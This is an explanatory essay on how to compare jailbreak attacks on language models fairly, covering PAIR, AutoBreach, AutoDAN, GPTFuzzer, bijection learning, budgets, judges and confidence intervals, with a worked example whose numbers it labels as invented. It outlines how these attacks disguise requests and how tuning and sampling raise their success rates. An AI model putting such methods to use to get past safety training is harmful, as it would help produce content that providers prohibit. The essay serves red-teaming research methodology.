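Researchers can weaken a baseline unintentionally, often for practical reasons. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR with three streams instead of 30 because they had limited computing resources, and they say they did not intend to reproduce the scores in the original papers. If a later paper copied their PAIR score into a table without the settings, its readers would not know that PAIR had run with fewer streams.

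Using a newer attacker model can also weaken a baseline. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBreach*, introduced an attack that disguises requests through wordplay and uses GPT-4 Turbo to run the search. For consistency, they first gave PAIR the same attacker model. But GPT-4 Turbo often refused to take part when given the harmful request, and PAIR's success rate fell on every target. They therefore went back to Vicuna, PAIR's original attacker, for the main comparison. They also tested AutoBreach with Vicuna as the attacker.

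| Target | PAIR with Vicuna | AutoBreach with Vicuna | PAIR with GPT-4 Turbo | AutoBreach with GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 52% | 64% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 6% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4% | 48% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 68% | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 60% | 32% | 90% |

On GPT-4 Turbo, AutoBreach leads PAIR by 58 points when both use GPT-4 Turbo as the attacker, by 40 when each uses the attacker that works better for it, and by 10 when both use Vicuna. With Vicuna as the attacker for both, PAIR wins on two of the five targets. Chen and colleagues let each method use the attacker that suits it best, which is reasonable, but much of AutoBreach's lead then depends on having a more capable attacker that does not refuse. Running PAIR with a stronger model that does not refuse would have been a better test of the two search methods.

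Chen and colleagues also limited every method except GCG, including AutoBreach, to 30 queries. The October 2023 version of PAIR allowed 60, and the later default was 90. A 30-query limit suits a method that needs few queries better than one that relies on many short streams.

AutoDAN's score on Llama 2 7B shows how hard it can be to explain a weak baseline. By keyword matching, it succeeded on 61% of requests in Liu and colleagues' own paper and 4% in Nguyen and colleagues' re-run. The two tests differed in several ways:

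| | Original paper | 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 520 from AdvBench | 50 from AdvBench |
| Version | AutoDAN-HGA | Described only as genetic |
| System prompt | None | Not listed |
| Share of best prompts kept unchanged | 10% | 5% |
| Model that rewrites prompts | GPT-4 | Not listed |
| Length of search | Up to 100 iterations, ending early if a response contains no refusal phrase | 100 steps, with no early stopping listed |
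| Refusal phrases | Mostly GCG's list, with additions | The study's own version of GCG's list |

The re-run also sampled its final response at temperature 0.8. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. On Vicuna, AutoDAN scored 100% in the re-run and 98% in the original paper, so the re-run did not fail in general, and a check on Vicuna alone would not have revealed a problem.

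Tuning creates a further imbalance because researchers usually develop a new attack over many test runs, then run the baseline once with its default settings. Suppose a new attack has 20 possible configurations, each with a true success rate of 50%. On 100 requests, chance typically moves each measured rate up or down by about five points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 configurations will score about 59% on average, so the new attack will appear to lead an equally good baseline by about nine points. The lead would probably be smaller in practice, because configurations tested on the same requests tend to succeed and fail together. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the configuration on one set of requests and reporting its score on another.

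### Equal queries can have unequal costs

Two attacks that draw the same number of responses from the target may still use very different amounts of computation. Some use other models to write, rewrite or check prompts, and others do long calculations on the target's probabilities or gradients. AutoBreach, for example, averaged only 2.9 queries per request on GPT-4 Turbo, but that count leaves out the model calls made before it contacts the target, when a second model rates each disguise and the attacker model revises it until the rating is high enough.

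Counting only target responses also understates how much computation ReNeLLM uses. It needed only 3.9 target responses on average in He and colleagues' test, but it may call its attacker model many times to rewrite a prompt before sending it. PAIR needs more target responses but far fewer attacker calls. No attack that uses an attacker model was the most efficient in both target responses and attacker calls at every level of success.

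He and colleagues count target responses as the main budget and report attacker calls separately. They argue that every black-box attack must query the target and that anyone can count the queries. Providers also limit how many prompts a user can send, and may suspend accounts that repeatedly send harmful ones.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, instead compared attacks by total computation. They ran PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and two other attacks on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests. They left each search unchanged but saved every prompt it produced, then generated many responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7. The usual procedure generates a single response at the end, which for GCG takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

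Beyer and colleagues found that spending some of the computation on extra responses from the target raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points without increasing total computation. In the best cases, it matched the usual success rate with about a hundredth of the computation. They also found that many of the search methods did little to make the target's responses more harmful. A new attack that draws many responses could therefore beat a baseline that draws one by using its computation more efficiently, even if its prompts are no better. Drawing extra responses for the baseline too would show whether this explains the difference.

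How researchers measure the resources an attack uses can also change the best way to run it. *Escaping Alignment* considers an attack that makes random changes to a prompt and can draw several responses to each version. If every response counts the same, the attacker should draw only one per version. But a model can reuse its processing of a prompt, so a second response to the same prompt may need less computation than a response to a new one. In the paper's example, if processing a prompt takes as much computation as writing one response, the best number of responses per version is about four. If it takes four times as much, the best number is about nine.

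*Jailbreak Foundry* runs each attack with the settings from that attack's original paper. This reproduces each method faithfully but leaves the budgets unequal, so the benchmark also reports the average number of tokens per query. PAIR was among the more successful attacks but used far more tokens per query than several others with competitive success rates.

The best measure of an attack's effort depends on the purpose. The number of responses it needs from the target model matters most to someone attacking a commercial chatbot that may block their account. Total computation matters more to a developer testing its own model, but outsiders usually cannot calculate it for closed models.

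### Reporting more than one configuration

A comparison with one version of PAIR may not hold for another. Maple and colleagues therefore argue that papers should report results for every configuration they test, and they propose two additional measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best configuration is from the average:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means all configurations do equally well, and a value near 1 means only a few work. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds.

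They tested nine configurations of PAIR, in the runs described earlier, and 36 of bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target an invented code and then sends the request in that code.

| Attack and target | Best configuration | Mean | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
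| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Union coverage is 18 to 33 points higher than the coverage of the best single configuration. Maple and colleagues see this as evidence that different configurations succeed on different requests, so a developer who defends only against the best one would miss many successful attacks.

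But part of the gap must come from extra tries. With three prompts per stream, PAIR's three strategies succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests to Mistral. If their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on 93% of requests, but the actual figure was 88%. Running the best strategy three times might have done as well as running each of the three once. Without that control, union coverage shows how many requests a persistent attacker can get answered, but not how much using different configurations helps.

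The VSM has a different weakness. It depends on which configurations the researchers include. Many of the bijection learning configurations never succeeded, and leaving them out would raise the mean and lower the VSM. Researchers can use the VSM to compare two attacks only if they chose both sets of configurations in a similar way.

Maple and colleagues respond to two likely objections. The first is that only the best configuration matters, since a real attacker would use it. They agree that papers should report it, but point out that an attacker can also try several configurations in turn. The second is that testing several configurations takes too many resources. They reply that researchers often do so anyway and need only publish the results, and that even partial results are more informative than a single score.

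Reporting all the configurations makes it much harder for a new attack to beat a baseline by accident. On Mistral, a new attack that scored 60% would beat PAIR with role-playing or logical appeal at three prompts per stream, but would score nine points below PAIR with authority endorsement. A paper that tested only one of these strategies could report that the new attack was better or worse than PAIR, depending on which strategy it used.

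## How should a fair comparison be designed and reported?

A fair comparison starts with the claim, because the claim determines which baselines, budget and requests are suitable. A researcher who runs the experiments first can usually find some claim that the results seem to support. The steps, in order, are:

1. State the claim: the new attack is stronger, cheaper, more transferable or different in kind.
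2. Fix each attack's access to the target and its query budget.
3. Choose baselines that fit the claim.
4. Fix the requests and the target's settings.
5. Tune every attack on requests that the final test will not use.
6. Run the attacks and save every prompt and response.
7. Have a judge score the responses without knowing which attack produced them.
8. Report the results at several budgets, with their uncertainty.

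### Four claims and the baselines they need

An attack is stronger if it succeeds more often than earlier attacks with the same access and budget. To show this, a researcher needs to compare it with the repeated-sampling baseline and the best earlier attacks, which differ from target to target. In a test on the JailbreakBench requests, He and colleagues gave several attacks 20 responses per request and used GPT-4o as the judge. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReNeLLM succeeded on 54% of requests and TAP on 12%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP succeeded on 43% and ReNeLLM on 21%. A researcher who used only one of them could easily pick the one that does badly on the chosen target.

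Comparisons of attack efficiency should include the budget spent on failed requests. *TRACE* (2026) does this by dividing the average budget per request by the success rate, which gives the budget used per success. In He and colleagues' main test, TAP used slightly fewer responses per request than Best-of-N but failed more often, so it needed about 57 responses per success, compared with about 52 for Best-of-N. PAIR needed 79 and GPTFuzzer 143. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates a cost in dollars by multiplying the price of one attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks an attacker tries and the number of attempts spent on each. This estimate is for finding a jailbreak that works reliably, which takes many more attempts to establish than a single success.

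A paper that claims its attack transfers better needs to run the transfer test described earlier, with the plain request as an extra baseline. Chu and colleagues transferred prompts from Vicuna to eight other models, where the plain request succeeded 40% of the time on average. AutoDAN's prompts succeeded 55% of the time, GPTFuzzer's 41% and PAIR's 40%. A new attack could therefore beat PAIR's transferred prompts and still do barely better than the plain request.

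An attack that is different in kind does not need the highest average success rate. *Jailbreak Foundry* separates how an attack searches for prompts from how it packages the request, for example as a story, as code or in another language. A paper should say which of the two is new and compare the attack with methods that share the other. It should also show that the attack succeeds on requests where the baselines fail even with the same number of extra tries. In Chu and colleagues' tests, Simple Adaptive Attacks had the highest average, but translating requests into Zulu worked better for terrorist content on Llama 3.1.

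### Requests that differ and that the target should refuse

AdvBench contains many near-duplicates. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) counts 24 requests about making a bomb among its 500 entries. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others, so they add less information than their number suggests. Suppose all 24 always succeed or fail together, while the other 476 are independent and equally difficult. The success rate is then only as precise as one from

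500² / (24² + 476) ≈ 238

independent requests. Real near-duplicates are less closely linked, so the loss is smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction for groups of related questions, known as clustered standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the ordinary one.

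Many researchers avoid the duplicates by using the 50 AdvBench requests from the original PAIR experiments. *For Research Purpose Only* describes this subset as still the most common test set for black-box attacks in November 2026. The subset removes most of the repetition but is a very small sample. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, which Chao and colleagues chose to be distinct and possible to fulfil in text. They took 18 from AdvBench and wrote 55 themselves.

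The requests must also be ones the target should refuse. Many of JailbreakRadar's 160 questions are not, which helps explain why the plain request succeeded on 31% to 52% of the 160. Chouldechova and colleagues judged seven of the questions about political activities borderline under OpenAI's policy and two clearly permissible. Many questions in this category ask whether the model can do something prohibited, not for the model to do it, so a model can say it could help and ask for details without yet producing anything harmful.

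The problem is concentrated in certain categories. The plain request succeeded 3% of the time on illegal activities but 94% on disclosing the use of AI. In six of the 16 categories, including adult content and political activities, it succeeded at least 78% of the time, with an average of about 85%. The average for the other ten was about 15%.

Chu and colleagues had two people confirm that each question violated its category. They suggest that developers pay less attention to mild violations during safety training, which may well be true. These questions are still poor material for comparing attacks, because the average jailbreak did worse than the plain request in all six categories. A set with many such questions therefore favours whichever attack interferes least with the model's answer.

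A researcher should check each request against the provider's policy and report how often the plain request, with no attack, succeeds. Removing requests because a particular baseline failed or succeeded on them is a mistake, since it builds that baseline's result into the test. A researcher who removes requests that the target answers without an attack should then collect new responses for the plain-request baseline.

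### Settings that define the target

Providers update models under the same name, so a name like "GPT-4o" doesn't fully identify a target. He et al. used the dated versions gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-5-2025-08-07, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro they used whichever versions the providers were serving at the time. When no dated version is available, researchers should alternate between the attacks over the same few days, so that an unannounced update affects them all.

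A report should also give the system prompt and the sampling settings. Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. At temperature 0, a model's chance of answering a request may go from 60% to 100%, or from 40% to 0%. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, this triples the variance between questions. Nguyen and colleagues kept their software's default temperature and listed the other sampling settings, which makes their results easier to relate to ordinary use.

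A fair comparison needs to limit both the length of the target's answer and how much of it the judge reads. He and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for ordinary models and 3,072 for reasoning models, which use some of their tokens to think. For both, the judge saw at most the first 1,024 tokens of the visible answer. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, success rates fell as responses got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge errors explain this, since adding text to a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless.

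Finally, a provider may filter prompts or responses outside the model. The researcher must decide whether the target is the model or the whole service, count blocked responses against the budget and report their number. Filters can change a ranking. In JailbreakRadar, for example, Simple Adaptive Attacks ranked first, but Prompt Guard cut its success rate to 0%, far below PAIR's.

### Tuning, running and judging

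Researchers should try the same number of configurations for every attack, using requests that are not in the final test. At this stage, they should also adapt any seeds and starting prompts that name another company's model. They should then freeze the settings before running the final test.

An equal budget does not make a comparison fair if a baseline's settings use it poorly. He and colleagues gave PAIR up to 100 responses per request but, according to their settings, ran it as one long series of revisions with no parallel streams. In PAIR's original tests, that arrangement did worse than many short streams, so the 60.8% average they report for PAIR may be too low. They also limited AutoDAN to eight iterations with a population of ten, although the original ran for up to 100 iterations. Trying a few arrangements on tuning requests would have shown whether these choices mattered. They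 did repeat the tests with a second attacker model, a useful check that few papers include.

During the final runs, the researcher should save every prompt, response and search decision so that others can later apply a different judge or a smaller budget. The final judge should be independent of every attack's search. It should see the request and the response but not the attack prompt, which would often reveal which attack was used. People should check the judge's verdicts separately for each attack.

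### How uncertain is a success rate?

Suppose an attack succeeds on 32 of 50 requests, or 64%. Another 50 requests of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate about 95% of the time. For yes-or-no results, the software library described in *evalci* (2026) offers the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

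Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.64 and n = 50, the interval is 0.630 ± 0.129, or roughly 50% to 76%. An earlier attack with a true rate of 55% could easily be just as good.

Miller recommends a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives nearly the same range here but works badly for small samples and extreme rates. If a baseline fails on all 50 requests, the simple formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were certain, while the Wilson interval is 0% to about 7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that simple intervals are also unreliable when researchers compare two models on a small set of shared questions, and recommends Bayesian intervals. Most jailbreak tests use 50 to 200 requests, so this warning applies to nearly all of them.

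Two attacks should face the same requests, which allows a paired test such as the exact McNemar test introduced earlier. Pairing helps because some requests are hard for every attack. The variance of the difference between two average scores is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n

where A and B are the two attacks' results on a request and Cov measures how far they rise and fall together. If the two variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The researcher would otherwise need twice as many requests for the same precision.

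The search also involves chance, so the researcher should repeat the whole search with new random seeds. Drawing more responses to the final prompt would miss most of this variation. Results from repeated runs on the same request are correlated, so the researcher should average them before calculating a standard error. Extra runs reduce the variance only up to a point, so they cannot replace extra requests. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds.

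Repeated runs matter most for GPTFuzzer's multi-request attack, in which one search supplies the templates for every request. A lucky search raises the score across all requests, and a confidence interval based only on the number of requests would not account for this variation between searches.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has developed a new black-box attack on a closed model. The team first tests the attack on the same 50 AdvBench requests it used for tuning, and scores all results with the judge used in the attack's search.

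| Attack | Responses per request | Set-up | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | Up to 100 | Tuned on the target | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| PAIR | Up to 10 | Default prompts, attacker model from 2023 | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| GPTFuzzer | 5 | Five old templates with names swapped | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| AutoDAN | 1 | Prompt transferred from Vicuna | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Plain request | 1 | Unmodified | 2 of 50 (4%) |

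The new attack had ten times PAIR's budget, a newer attacker model, a judge that favored it and requests already used in its development. These advantages may explain why the team could report that its attack is more than three times as effective as PAIR, the best baseline. Chance does not explain the lead, because the 95% intervals are 69% to 90% for the new attack and 14% to 37% for PAIR.

The team starts again and, before running anything, states two claims, that the new attack succeeds more often than the baselines within 100 responses per request and that it also does so within ten. It selects 200 distinct requests that clearly break the provider's policy and another 50 for tuning. The new attack, PAIR and GPTFuzzer all search on the target, with the same current attacker model and the same number of trial configurations. GPTFuzzer runs a separate search for each request. Repeated sampling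 sends the plain request up to 100 times at the service's normal temperature.

AutoDAN cannot search on the closed model, so the team runs both AutoDAN and the new attack on the same downloadable model. For each request, the team then sends the closed model up to 100 finished prompts from each attack. An independent judge, checked against human labels, scores all the responses.

| Attack | Search runs on | Success within 100 responses | 95% interval |
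|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | Target | 132 of 200 (66%) | 59% to 72% |
| PAIR | Target | 124 of 200 (62%) | 55% to 68% |
| GPTFuzzer | Target | 92 of 200 (46%) | 39% to 53% |
| Repeated sampling | No search | 58 of 200 (29%) | 23% to 36% |
| New attack, transferred | Downloadable model | 34 of 200 (17%) | 12% to 23% |
| AutoDAN, transferred | Downloadable model | 30 of 200 (15%) | 11% to 21% |

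The lead over PAIR has shrunk from 58 points to four. The new attack succeeds on 30 requests where PAIR fails, and PAIR succeeds on 22 where the new attack fails, which gives p ≈ 0.33. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about three points in PAIR's favour to 11 in the new attack's. The team therefore cannot claim that its attack is stronger than PAIR at this budget, though it is clearly stronger than GPTFuzzer and repeated sampling.

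The transfer results do not support a claim either. The new attack leads AutoDAN by two points (p ≈ 0.60 if it succeeds on 18 of the 32 requests where only one of the two attacks works), and both do worse than repeating the plain request.

The saved responses also show how success grows with the budget:

| Responses allowed | New attack | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
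| 1 | 17% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 24% | 11% | 6% |
| 10 | 52% | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 30 | 61% | 52% | 31% | 18% |
| 100 | 66% | 62% | 46% | 29% |

Within ten responses, the new attack leads PAIR by 17 percentage points. Only the new attack succeeds on 50 requests, and only PAIR succeeds on 16, so p is below 0.001. The interval for the difference is about 9 to 25 points. The team chose the ten-response budget in advance. If it had instead picked the budget where the curve showed the largest gap, the test would have overstated the evidence.

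Two more complete runs give similar results. At ten responses, the new attack scores 52%, 50% and 53% across the three runs, and PAIR scores 35%, 37% and 33%. At 100 responses, the new attack scores 66%, 63% and 68%, and PAIR scores 62%, 65% and 60%, so the ranges overlap.

Which attack is more efficient depends on whether we count responses from the target model or calls to the attacker model. The new attack uses 41 responses per request on average and PAIR uses 50, which gives about 62 and 81 responses per success. However, the new attack calls its attacker model four times for every prompt it sends, while PAIR calls its own once, so the new attack needs about 248 attacker calls per success and PAIR needs about 81. The new attack is therefore better suited to someone whose account the provider may suspend, but it is probably more expensive for someone who pays mainly for the attacker model.

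The comparison still supports the claim that the new attack succeeds more often than PAIR on this target when each request allows only ten responses. This claim is much narrower than a threefold lead, but it is useful and another team could check it.

### What should researchers standardise?

Researchers disagree about how best to make comparisons fair, and one proposal is to use shared benchmarks. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues compare each attacked request with the same request without the attack. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. A benchmark that reported only attack success would not have shown this.

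Benchmarks differ in what they hold constant. *Jailbreak Foundry* keeps each attack's published settings, while He and colleagues give every attack the same number of responses from the target model. Ranking search methods requires this equal budget.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should define what they are measuring before they standardise how they measure it. Identical conditions do not correct for a judge that errs more on one attack than on another. The MLCommons results support this concern. Maple and colleagues had to exclude one of their 12 attacks from the analysis because the evaluator could not handle it properly. Conditions also do not always have to be identical. For instance, researchers comparing toxic speech in English and French need one definition of toxicity but a different test for each language.

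A third view is that adaptation matters most. The Simple Adaptive Attacks paper found that the best attack differs between targets, so a fixed set of prompts can make a weak model look safe. A developer who wants to know the worst an attacker could do should let each attack adapt as much as possible. But adaptation takes skill and time, and researchers tend to spend more of both on their own method, which makes it hard to rank attacks fairly.

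These proposals can be combined. Validity should come first, because standardisation cannot fix harmless requests or an inaccurate judge. After that, giving each attack the same budget and letting it adapt seems fairer than using fixed prompts or published defaults. Shared benchmarks are most useful for supplying the requests, targets and judge.

### The cost objection

Rerunning several baselines properly can be expensive. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) used GCG as a baseline, but no published GCG prompts were available, and regenerating them for all of AdvBench would have cost too much. The researchers used the 50-request subset, partly for this reason and partly because the full set contains duplicates. In the worked example, a single attack could require 20,000 target responses (200 requests with up to 100 responses each), before any repeated runs.

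Writing the code for a baseline is now much less of an obstacle. *Jailbreak Foundry* uses AI agents to turn a paper into working code in 28 minutes on average. For eight of its 30 attacks, the agents had only the paper's text. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. The overall average was almost the same as the published one, but this makes the reproduction look slightly better than it was, because only attacks that fell more than ten points short got an extra round of repair. The 5.7-point difference is also larger than many of the leads that papers report, so a researcher should still check a rebuilt baseline on its original target.

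Maple and colleagues argue that reporting results from several configurations requires almost no extra resources. A team can also plot success against budget using only the attempts it has saved. If it cannot afford the full design, it can test fewer targets or baselines and make a narrower claim. Cutting only the baselines' budgets would also save money, but it would make the comparison useless.

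A study does not always need to rank attacks or models. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for existence proofs, which aim to show that a weakness exists. For that, researchers need only one response that experts confirm as harmful, along with the target's version and settings. Their attack does not have to outperform PAIR or any other attack. The exception no longer applies if the researchers claim that their attack works better than others or that one model is safer than another.

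### A checklist for reviewers

- Does the paper say whether its attack is stronger, cheaper, more transferable or different in kind?
- Do the baselines include repeated sampling and an earlier attack known to work well on this target?
- Are the requests distinct and clearly against policy, and how often does the plain request succeed?
- Does the paper give the target's version or test dates, system prompt, temperature, answer length and filters?
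- Did every attack get the same number of target responses and the same tuning effort, on requests outside the final test?
- Does the paper say which AutoDAN it used, and label transferred prompts as such?
- Is the final judge independent of the searches, and did people check it on each attack's responses?
- Are there confidence intervals, a paired test and repeated full runs?
- Does the lead hold at more than one budget, and what did the attacker model cost?
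- Do the title and abstract claim only what the experiment tested?
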